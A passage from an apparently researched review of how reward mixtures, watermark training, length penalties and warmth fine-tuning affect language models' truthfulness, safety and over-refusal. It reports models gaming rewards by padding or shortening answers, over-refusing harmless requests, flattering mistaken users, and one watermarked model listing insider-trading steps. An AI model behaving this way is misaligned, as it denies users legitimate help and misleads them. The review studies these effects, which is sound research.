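The detector was already very accurate without any watermark tuning, so much of what it detects may be the models' ordinary way of answering. Tuning mainly reduced false alarms. That is a large practical gain, because a false alarm could lead to someone being wrongly accused of passing off machine text as their own.

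The safety changes are harder to interpret. The score comes from a single model, released with the dataset, that estimates how harmful an answer is. It rose by 0.27 for OPT and fell by 0.25 for Llama. Each condition was run only once, so we can't tell whether these changes are larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. The results show only that, at equal weights, the safety score did not collapse on two small models, which is a narrower claim than Xu and colleagues' conclusion that watermark tuning does not harm utility. The paper doesn't test honesty or over-refusal, and it tries only one value of α, so it can't show whether a heavier watermark would have done more damage.

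The example answers in the paper's appendix suggest why those missing tests matter. OPT scores far above Llama on safety, but it also refuses nearly every request. When asked how mobsters make most of their money, it refuses to answer with or without the watermark, and refusals like this get good harm scores.

The watermark may even have strengthened the habit. Of seven example answers from the watermarked OPT, five call the question unsuitable or inappropriate, compared with one of seven from the unwatermarked version. Repeating a stock refusal phrase would be an easy way to make a model's answers recognisable. Seven examples picked by the researchers can't establish whether the watermark had this effect, but an over-refusal test could have.

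Llama's examples differ. In one, a user who admits to an affair asks for a reliable brand of condoms. The unwatermarked model first reproaches the user and names no brand, while the watermarked model names three. The watermarked reply might score worse on harm, although it answers the question. The watermarked Llama also told a user "I don't think I've ever said anything that I regret", which claims a personal history it doesn't have, and none of the paper's measures would detect that problem.

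Xu and colleagues designed their watermark to survive rewording, and to a fair extent it does. After the strongest paraphrasing by one of their two tools, the AUC for detecting it in OPT's safety answers was still 0.96, compared with 0.63 for a standard watermark applied during generation. They attribute this to a signal at the level of meaning rather than individual words. This is also a general reason to expect side effects, because a reward that acts on meaning can more easily change what the model asserts and what it declines.

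### Later watermarks in the weights

*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most direct successor, adds a watermark to a model that writes code, intended to let owners prove where a program came from. It uses GRPO, retrains the detector periodically, and weights the detector's score at 0.4 and the share of passed tests at 0.6.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the watermarked model solved 58.2% at the first attempt, compared with 55.2% for the fine-tuned model it started from. First-attempt scores also rose by one to four points on the three other benchmarks. The watermark reward probably did not cause these gains, because the same training run also rewarded working code, which the starting model's fine-tuning had not. Javidnia and colleagues report no run with only the reward for working code, and such a run might have gained more. Their watermark, with a detection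 AUC between 0.71 and 0.91, is also much weaker than the one Xu and colleagues obtained. Like Xu and colleagues, they tried only one pair of reward weights and tested neither honesty nor refusals.

*R-CoT* (2026) also trains with GRPO on a weighted sum of rewards, but it limits the watermark to prompts that combine a mathematics problem with secret trigger words. On those prompts, the model adds redundant checking steps to its reasoning. One term rewards these steps and another rewards the right answer. In principle, this limits the side effects for ordinary users, who never type the trigger. The habit could still spread to prompts without the trigger, much as the effects of OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward spread beyond their intended context.

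Reinforcement learning can also improve a watermark without changing the language model. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) trains a separate network to decide which words count as marked. The rewards still conflicted. One was meant to make the watermark disappear if someone edited hate speech into a marked text, but the network could earn it by detecting hate speech and treating every hateful text as unmarked.

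### Watermarks applied while the model writes

The best evidence on watermarks and alignment comes from models that had no watermark training. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) compares two schemes applied to finished chat models, changing only how the software picks each token.

In KGW, named after its inventors' initials, a secret function of the preceding tokens splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at every position. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before choosing the next token. A δ of 2 multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by exp(2), or about 7.4. A detector counts the green tokens in a text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a text of 200 tokens would have 50 green ones on average by chance. A count of 80 is 4.9 standard deviations higher, which would almost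 never happen by chance.

The Gumbel scheme, which Scott Aaronson proposed, leaves the model's scores unchanged and replaces the random draw that selects each token. For each candidate token, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random. The software picks the token with the largest value of log P − log(−log r), where P is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is chosen with exactly probability P, so researchers call the scheme distortion-free. With one fixed key, however, the same prompt always produces the same answer.

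Verma and colleagues measured honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers from 0 to 5. Truthfulness fell in all four main models under both watermarking schemes, and fell more under KGW. Among three larger models, Mistral-Small-24B's score dropped considerably, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B stayed close to their unwatermarked scores.

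With a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused more often and Qwen2-7B refused less often. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% under KGW and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless requests fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B hardly changed on harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers. In one example, Llama refused to explain how to commit insider trading undetected, but its watermarked version recast the request as a thought experiment and began listing steps.

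Verma and colleagues attribute the split to chance. Words are assigned to the red and green lists without regard to meaning, so words a model needs for refusing may be red and words that lead into a harmful answer may be green. Which of these happens depends on the model's vocabulary and habits.

This fits KGW better than Gumbel, which is distortion-free and so should leave average behaviour unchanged, yet caused the larger shifts in refusals. The way the scheme chooses the first word of the answer may explain this, though that would need a test with several keys. Chat software ends every prompt with the same few formatting tokens. If the scheme uses only those tokens as context, the same r values are used to choose the first word of every answer, and one key could consistently favour "Sorry" over "Sure". The effect would average out across keys but not for users of a single key.

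Results from Xu and colleagues, who applied three generation-time watermarking schemes to their safety-trained models, show earlier signs of the problem. On Llama2-7B, the trained watermark scored 2.698 for safety, compared with 2.012 for KGW and −0.945 and −2.788 for two key-based schemes. The key-based schemes could not use the same sampling settings as the others, which may explain part of their lower scores.

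Developers report better results with watermarks in their products. Anthropic saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, and cites a Google DeepMind trial in which users rated watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers about equally. Verma and colleagues did not test SynthID-Text, and they sampled at temperature 1.0, which produces unlikely words more often than the 0.7 they consider typical of deployed systems. The harm they measured shrank as temperature fell. But user ratings are not a sensitive way to detect changes in truthfulness or refusals.

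Watermarking may work especially poorly on short answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a co-chair of the EU code said quality suffers only in texts below about 200 tokens. Many refusals are shorter than that and also leave little room for a watermark, and for OPT the AUC of KGW fell from 0.97 on news text to 0.79 on safety answers. This is another reason to train a watermark into the model, and also a reason to expect training to put the watermark into the wording of refusals.

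### Reading safety together with over-refusal

Verma and colleagues conclude that the watermarked Phi-3-Mini became more cautious without getting better at recognising harm. Judged only by its number of unsafe answers, the model would have seemed to improve. They propose that researchers always consider the over-refusal rate alongside any safety gain.

Suppose a model declines 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones, and after a change in training it declines 940 of the harmful ones. If it still declines 50 harmless requests, it has become better at distinguishing the two kinds. If it now declines 200, its safety score is the same as in the first case, but the 40 fewer harmful answers come with 150 more needless refusals, and a developer could have achieved much the same result by telling the old model to be more careful.

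The rule also applies to losses in safety. Qwen2-7B became somewhat less safe and somewhat more willing to help, which is a different fault from forgetting what is dangerous. In the results of Xu and colleagues, OPT's gain of 0.27 may reflect extra caution, as in Phi-3-Mini, and Llama's loss of 0.25 may reflect extra willingness to help, as in Qwen2-7B, but the safety score alone isn't enough to tell.

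### Choosing among several answers

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. The software generates two to four watermarked answers, a separate reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With four candidates, truthfulness matched or exceeded the unwatermarked level in all the models they tested, and unsafe answers and over-refusals generally fell. A second reward model gave similar results, although Phi-3-Mini's over-refusals rose slightly under KGW. Choosing the most fluent candidate did not work, because a fluent answer can be false or harmful.

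A short calculation explains why so few candidates suffice. If reward scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers beats the average answer by at least

σ · √(log n / (π log 2))

This comes to 0.56σ for two answers, 0.80σ for four and 0.98σ for eight. Two answers therefore make up for a watermark that lowers the average score by up to about half a standard deviation, and each further doubling adds less.

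The Gumbel scheme produces the same answer every time, which leaves nothing to choose from, so Verma and colleagues added a random draw. With this change, the scheme is no longer distortion-free. In a choice between two tokens, one with a probability of 0.9 now appears about 82% of the time. Choosing between two answers barely weakened detection. On Llama, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed watermarks and false alarms, stayed at 0.937 for KGW and fell from 0.959 to 0.955 for Gumbel.

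However, the comparison makes resampling look better than it is, because it sets the best of several watermarked answers against a single unwatermarked one. Picking the best of four would improve an unwatermarked model's output too. Resampling compensates for the damage without removing it, and requires generating at least twice as much text.

### What carries over to trained watermarks

Verma and colleagues did not change any model weights, so their percentages cannot be used to predict the effect of a detector reward. A generation-time scheme favours tokens without regard to meaning, and no other objective counteracts it. In the mixture used by Xu and colleagues, the preference reward can penalise a watermark that makes answers worse, which may be why the trained watermark reduced Llama's safety less than the generation-time schemes did. But unlike a random list of green words, the detector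 can also reward meaning and tone directly, and the resulting tendencies remain in the weights whatever sampling method is used.

Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2-7B shifted in opposite directions, so a trained watermark may also have opposite effects on different models. A developer would have to test each watermarked model for truthfulness, unsafe answers and over-refusal.

Resampling should be easy to apply to a trained watermark, since the model samples normally and its candidates already differ. But it could weaken detection. If the most strongly marked answers tend to be worse, using a reward model to pick the best candidate will also tend to select the one hardest to trace. Verma and colleagues suggest building the selection into preference training as future work, which would make their remedy part of a reward mixture.

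## A penalty on long answers

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chat model with a penalty for every token it wrote. Its answers became a sixth shorter, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its stated confidence rose slightly. In other studies, length penalties lowered accuracy, made little difference or usefully stopped a model from padding its answers, depending on what else the reward encouraged.

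### What a token costs

A language model runs its network again for every token it writes, so long answers take more time and hardware than short ones. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, measured about 31 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters on one data-centre chip. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, cite a finding that such models use about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while an ordinary chat model needs about 10. At 31 tokens per second, the reasoning model's answer would take about 32 seconds and the chat model's about a third of a second.

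The simplest way to discourage this is to subtract a fixed price per token, as Lamparth and colleagues did:

R = r − λ · (tokens / 100)

Here r is the reward model's score and λ sets the size of the length penalty. When a program can check the answers, developers often apply the penalty only to correct ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a version in which a correct answer earns 1 − γ · length and a wrong one earns 0, with γ small enough that correctness still matters more than length. L1, one of the methods in the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), puts a target length in the prompt and rewards the model both for answering correctly and for keeping to that length.

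### Less accurate and more confident

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public set of varied requests. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens, and a fixed public reward model scored them. The team set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds, for a total of twelve runs of 600 steps each. The table gives the averages.

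| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

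Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC given for the watermark detectors. Here it is the chance that the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the added overconfidence came from lost accuracy. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while stated confidence rose by only 4 points and was about 80% in both cases. A user who knew this could lower every stated confidence by a fixed rule, but this would not improve the AUROC because the answers would keep the same order.

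The control runs, at λ = 0, used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and their confidence, accuracy and AUROC stayed about where they were before training. So the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary preference training. At λ = 8 the changes in all four measures of confidence and free-form accuracy are statistically significant, though with four seeds the range for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4 the changes are at or near the edge of significance.

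The drop in accuracy is harder to explain. Answers on the trivia test consist only of a best guess and a probability, so there was hardly any text to cut. The penalty applied to open-ended requests in training, but its effect spread to short factual answers. Multiple-choice accuracy held up, which suggests that the model had not simply lost the knowledge. The model may have declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy because the grader would mark "I don't know" as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues think this unlikely, and the rise in stated confidence also counts against it, but they did not measure refusals.

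Other work gives some reason to think they should have. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who applied a similar penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Those models still exploited the reward late in training, mainly through over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised run.

The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 600 steps, so it is also unclear how much of this would happen in a commercial system. A larger model may retain its facts better. It may also write more padding that can be cut, whereas these answers averaged only about 200 tokens to begin with, so the length penalty soon removed useful text. Longer training could make the damage worse. The team set β, which controls how strongly training discourages moving away from the starting model, to 0.02.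 At the optimum, a one-point reward difference would then change the odds between two answers by a factor of exp(50). GRPO's rescaling of scores weakens that effect considerably, but answers became only one sixth shorter, which still suggests that training stopped far from the optimum. Nobody has repeated the experiment with another reward model or set of prompts.

### The price of a caveat

A caveat such as "I'm not certain of this date, so please check it in a reliable source before you use it in your article" is about 25 tokens long. The length penalty for it is 25 × 4/100 = 1 reward point at λ = 4, and 2 points at λ = 8. If the reward model scores the answer half a point higher with the caveat, training without a penalty favours including it. With the penalty, the caveat lowers the total reward by 0.5 points at λ = 4 and by 1.5 points at λ = 8, so training favours leaving it out.

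A length penalty applies whether or not the text is needed, so a 25-token warning about a wild guess lowers the reward as much as 25 tokens of pleasantries. Training is most likely to remove the text that adds least to the reward model's score per token, which may well include caveats. Lamparth and colleagues collect earlier findings that reward models score an answer higher when someone appends a higher confidence figure, and can rank a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Other work they cite found that models write longer answers when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate, so a length penalty falls hardest on the answers where doubt is most appropriate.

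This account fits the results, but the experiment doesn't confirm it. The team did not count caveats or check whether this reward model favours confidence. If it does, the preference was too weak to raise stated confidence in the runs without a penalty. They suggest testing for the preference directly by comparing the reward model's scores for answers of equal length that state different levels of confidence.

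### Do shorter answers flatter more?

The penalty did not clearly affect sycophancy. When a user challenged a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. The untrained model already did so 65% of the time, so there was limited room for sycophancy to increase.

A different kind of sycophancy does go with shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people on a Reddit forum who asked whether they had behaved badly. They included only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. A judge model labelled 39% of the answers as endorsing what the poster did. Among answers to the same post, and after adjusting for each model's usual length, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 109 to 140).

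This is plausible, since telling someone they were wrong usually takes some explanation, often of the other person's view. At four to five characters per token, the difference is 25 to 30 tokens, about as long as the caveat above. With λ at 4, the length penalty alone would give an endorsing answer an advantage of about one reward point.

However, the analysis shows only that short answers and endorsement occur together. When the models were asked separately for just a verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of their written advice. In two of the eight models, endorsing answers were not shorter on average. Nobody has trained a model with a length penalty and then measured how often it endorses bad behaviour. The challenge test in the GRPO experiment measures whether a model sticks to a fact instead.

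### When a penalty costs accuracy and when it helps

A much larger model also lost accuracy under a length penalty. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, reports training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. Its main test, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every item on a checklist. The model scored 22.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 24.6% after reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of checklist items met.

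The reinforcement learning also made the answers much longer, and the model failed slightly more often on items that test for made-up content. The team therefore tried penalizing long reasoning. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens and steadily reduced the reward to zero at 16,000. Median reasoning length dropped from 10,481 tokens to 4,012, about half the length at which the penalty began, and accuracy fell to 20.9%, lower than before reinforcement learning. The team suggests that performance fell most on tasks with many steps. They do not report whether the penalty reduced made-up content, though that was one reason for trying it.

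A reward that favours long answers can be just as harmful, though, when there is no length penalty. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a penalty wrote ever longer final answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, a sign that it was padding answers to exploit the reward. With a penalty, reasoning and answers grew together. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward for reasoning steps made answers grow without limit, and without a matching gain in accuracy, until the researchers added a penalty. Under plain GRPO, with no reward for the reasoning, the same model's answers shrank almost to nothing. How much length penalty is useful therefore depends on whether the other rewards already favour longer or shorter answers.

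### Charging only correct answers

Like the threshold that the NVIDIA team added to its length reward, a length penalty applied only to correct answers should protect accuracy, but Li and colleagues show how GRPO can undo that protection. Suppose a model writes six answers to a problem, and the three correct ones are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. With the penalty, their rewards are 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong answers get 0. The average of all six rewards is 0.255, so the longest correct answer falls below it. The penalty changes that answer's training signal from about 1 to −0.17, and the model becomes less likely to solve the problem that way, even if some problems need 4,000 tokens.

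The proposed remedy, DRPO, compares correct answers only with one another when it assigns credit for length, so a long correct answer gets a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. GDPO separates the rewards but still compares each answer with the whole group. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DRPO wrote 77% less and lost 1.1% in accuracy. The best competing method cut length by 68% and lost 4.3% in accuracy.

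Other teams restrict the penalty further. *SmartThinker* (2026) penalizes a correct answer only when it is longer than the estimated best length for that problem, and *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards brevity only on questions where every sampled answer is correct. Neither method discourages long answers to hard problems, at least until the model can solve them.

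*GRPO-LEAD* (2025) raises a problem closer to honesty. Pressure to be brief gives a model less room to reconsider a mistake, and it can encourage vague or unfinished answers that sometimes pass as correct. The paper's remedy is to score every wrong answer −1. If a correct answer scores about 1, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of about 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. But this wouldn't teach a model to admit ignorance, because "I don't know" also counts as incorrect and scores −1. To encourage such admissions, a developer would have to score them higher than wrong guesses.

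### When a reward for supported claims shortens answers

Answers can also get shorter when no reward depends on length. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small models with a reward of 1 if a judge found no unsupported sentences in the answer and 0 otherwise. This is about as close as current methods come to rewarding honesty directly.

The reward strongly favors short answers. Suppose each sentence has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer of 16 sentences then earns the reward 44% of the time, one of 8 sentences 66% and one of 4 sentences 81%. A model can therefore raise its score by writing fewer sentences, even if each sentence is no more likely to be supported.

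In early runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge, which prevented the most extreme shortening. Even with this penalty, training raised the share of fully supported answers from 21% to 51% but cut the average number of factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.6. The answers covered 16% of the points on a checklist written for each question, down from 36% before training. Qwen3-4B showed smaller changes in the same direction.

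Rewarding only coverage of the checklist had the opposite effect. Qwen3-4B wrote 36 factual sentences per answer instead of 16, and the share of fully supported answers fell from 21% to 10%. The best compromise was a weighted sum, with 0.5 on support, 0.4 on coverage and 0.1 on whether a judge preferred the answer to the original model's. It improved both models' support and coverage, as well as their creative writing, which they had not been trained for. On Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 27% and coverage rose from 46% to 50%.

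Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as refusal-like, but they did not count refusals or test harmful requests, so their result concerns helpfulness and factual support. It also shows that a measure of honesty can improve because the model asserts less, so a developer also needs to measure what the answers leave out.

### Shorter reasoning, safety and hallucination

Most tests of concise-reasoning methods cover only mathematics and similar tasks. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested shortened models on safety and hallucination, comparing each with the model it came from. The safety score is the share of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests that got a safe response, according to an automatic judge. The hallucination test used FaithEval questions that the accompanying text does not answer, and the score is the share of responses that point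 this out. The table gives a selection of results, with the average number of reasoning tokens on each test in brackets.

| Model | Version | Safe on HarmBench | Admits FaithEval question has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Original | 21.5% (655) | 51.0% (1,125) |
| | L1 | 20.3% (643) | 34.6% (395) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Original | 30.5% (738) | 60.2% (373) |
| | L1 | 29.0% (633) | 56.4% (362) |
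| | DPO | 34.8% (567) | 63.4% (231) |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 68.8% (682) | 75.8% (523) |
| | L1 | 58.8% (553) | 79.0% (373) |
| | "Be concise" prompt | 63.0% (880) | 73.4% (518) |
| | DPO | 65.0% (648) | 75.0% (452) |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Original | 71.5% (1,378) | 68.4% (398) |
| | DPO | 82.2% (376) | 75.2% (546) |

L1 rewards the model for both answering correctly and keeping to a target length, so it is a reward mixture. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered safety by ten points, a drop too large to attribute to chance with 400 requests. The model also completed more harmful tasks when it could use tools (62% compared with 55%), though that test had only 176 cases. Its hallucination score improved slightly. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, safety barely changed, but the model admitted that a question had no answer 16 points less often.

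The length target may not have caused the loss of safety. Balaji and colleagues point out that L1's developers trained it only on mathematics and science, and such training could weaken refusals whatever the reward for length. A control run with the same problems and no length target would separate the two possible causes, but Zeng and colleagues tested finished public models and had no such run. The hallucination result for the smallest model is better evidence that the length target did harm, because DeepScaleR, the model it was trained from, had already been through reinforcement learning on mathematics.

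The losses also don't rise and fall with the number of tokens saved. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise made its responses on HarmBench less safe, even though they got longer. Thinkless, which trains a model to decide when to reason at length, lowered another small model's FaithEval score from 53% to 36%, even though the model's reasoning on that test got longer.

Training for brevity did no detectable harm in several cases. Zeng and colleagues built their own version of this training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They kept only pairs in which the better answer was also shorter. Two of the three models they trained improved on both safety and hallucination. The third, Qwen3-8B, lost 3.8 points on safety, which could be chance, and less than a point on hallucination. It wrote 19% less reasoning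 on two sets of mathematics problems without losing accuracy, although its reasoning got slightly longer on harder competition problems.

These results are encouraging, but the pairs rewarded quality and brevity together, so good examples may have protected the models more than the method did. Zeng and colleagues also didn't test over-refusal, so the rise from 71.5% to 82.2% on HarmBench could partly come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

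Zeng and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives a model a chance to notice that a request is harmful. Balaji and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained L1 models further on safety prompts, with a reward that combined an automatic safety verdict and a length target, and the models became safer. The same models responded safely more often to a set of 60 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, when the researchers raised their reasoning budget from 512 tokens to as many as 3,600. That comparison changes only the budget at the time of use, so it doesn't show how a length penalty in training affects safety. It suggests, however, that a developer who adds such a penalty should test refusals at the reasoning lengths the product will use.

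## Training a model to sound warm

Many chatbot makers want their products to sound friendly, and some train for it directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five language models to answer more warmly, and the models then got factual questions wrong about 7 percentage points more often. The study used supervised fine-tuning, not a reward mixture, so it is only indirect evidence about what a warmth reward would do.

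### More errors, especially for sad or mistaken users

Ibrahim and colleagues chose 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. They balanced the selection across six types, including factual questions, creative writing and refusals. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts while adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings.

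The team trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies and tested each after two passes through the data. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a small language model to measure how much more likely each answer was after phrases like "My friend said" than after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

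The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (a set of medical exam questions), plus 125 prompts that try to get a model to promote disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tests. This is a large change, since the original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test.

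A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate", and the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. All four task averages fall below that range, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

The researchers also added a sentence to each question that gave personal context and, in some versions, a false belief. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

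| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own, so sadness accounts for most of the emotional effect. Warm models did about 11 points worse when the user stated a false belief. They also did about 7 points worse on the same questions without the belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from a greater tendency to agree with the user.

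### What the controls rule out

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the warm models had simply become less capable, using MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for mathematics. Scores stayed about the same, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. This makes a general loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely for the other four models. But MMLU is multiple-choice, which leaves little room for a warm style to affect the answer, and its scores also did not reflect the harm from the length penalty.

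Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, which might make it more likely to repeat falsehoods. The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, about as often as the originals, so weakened safeguards are probably not the explanation.

Answer length explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the difference in length accounts for about half a point. With length included in the regression, warmth training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

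The most important control used the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The team trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on these versions. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. This rules out the choice of conversations, and fine-tuning in general, as the cause of the warm models' extra errors for those three models.

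Comparing warm and cold models doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth. Llama-70b's gains suggest that directness itself may improve accuracy, which would widen the gap between the two. The cold version of GPT-4o may also have changed less, because its unstable training required a lower learning rate. A third version trained on ChatGPT's unmodified replies would have provided a neutral baseline.

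Finally, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and put the warmth instructions in the three models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Accuracy often fell too, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a false belief, but the losses were generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The trade-off therefore doesn't depend entirely on the rewritten training data.

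### Training on the same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from their results.

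| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the single questions in the tests. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT's old replies were worse than what these newer models could already write.

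This seriously challenges the *Nature* result for small models. The cold control didn't include Llama-8b, the only model that lost general knowledge, so plain fine-tuning may have caused much of its decline. The critique is less convincing for larger models, where cold training on similar conversations did little harm. Shi and colleagues also trained on nearly ten times as many conversations and at twice the learning rate that the Oxford team used for its open models, though for one pass instead of two.

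The two studies also used different tests. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. They didn't test these ShareGPT-trained models on factual questions from sad users, where the *Nature* study found one of its largest effects. Their sycophancy test asks about matters of opinion, and Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time before training, so it could hardly detect an increase.

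### Did the model learn to sacrifice candour, or did the rewrites teach it to?

People often soften bad news or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learned this association from human text, so training a model to sound warm also makes it less willing to contradict the user. They also suggest that the people who compared answers in earlier preference training may have favoured warm answers over correct ones, and that warmth training amplifies the result. Either explanation would account for why the damage was greatest when the user was sad or mistaken, whereas a general loss of ability would not.

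The rewriting could also have introduced errors. The Oxford team compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, which is too few to rule this out. Even if all 50 were faithful, up to about 6% of the full set, or 220 replies, could have changed in meaning. For *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) checked 100 of their own GPT-4o rewrites by hand and judged that 5 had not preserved the content.

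Careless mistakes by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain the result, since it also wrote the cold versions. Mistakes specific to the warm style are harder to rule out. When told to reassure the user, GPT-4o might drop a correction or add a word of approval, and a model trained on those replies would learn to do the same. The system-prompt experiment used no rewritten replies and still showed a loss, but it used the same warmth instructions, including the one to validate feelings. Some of the agreement the researchers measured may therefore have come from their own instructions.

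Nobody has yet separated these explanations. Researchers could have people check every warm reply for dropped corrections and added agreement, then train a model only on the replies that pass. If the model still made these errors, the learned association would be the better explanation.

### Does warmth weaken refusals?

Cheung and Yang report that warmth training makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, which seems to contradict the *Nature* finding. They trained four small models on ShareGPT replies they had rewritten with the Oxford team's method, then counted how many of 300 harmful requests succeeded.

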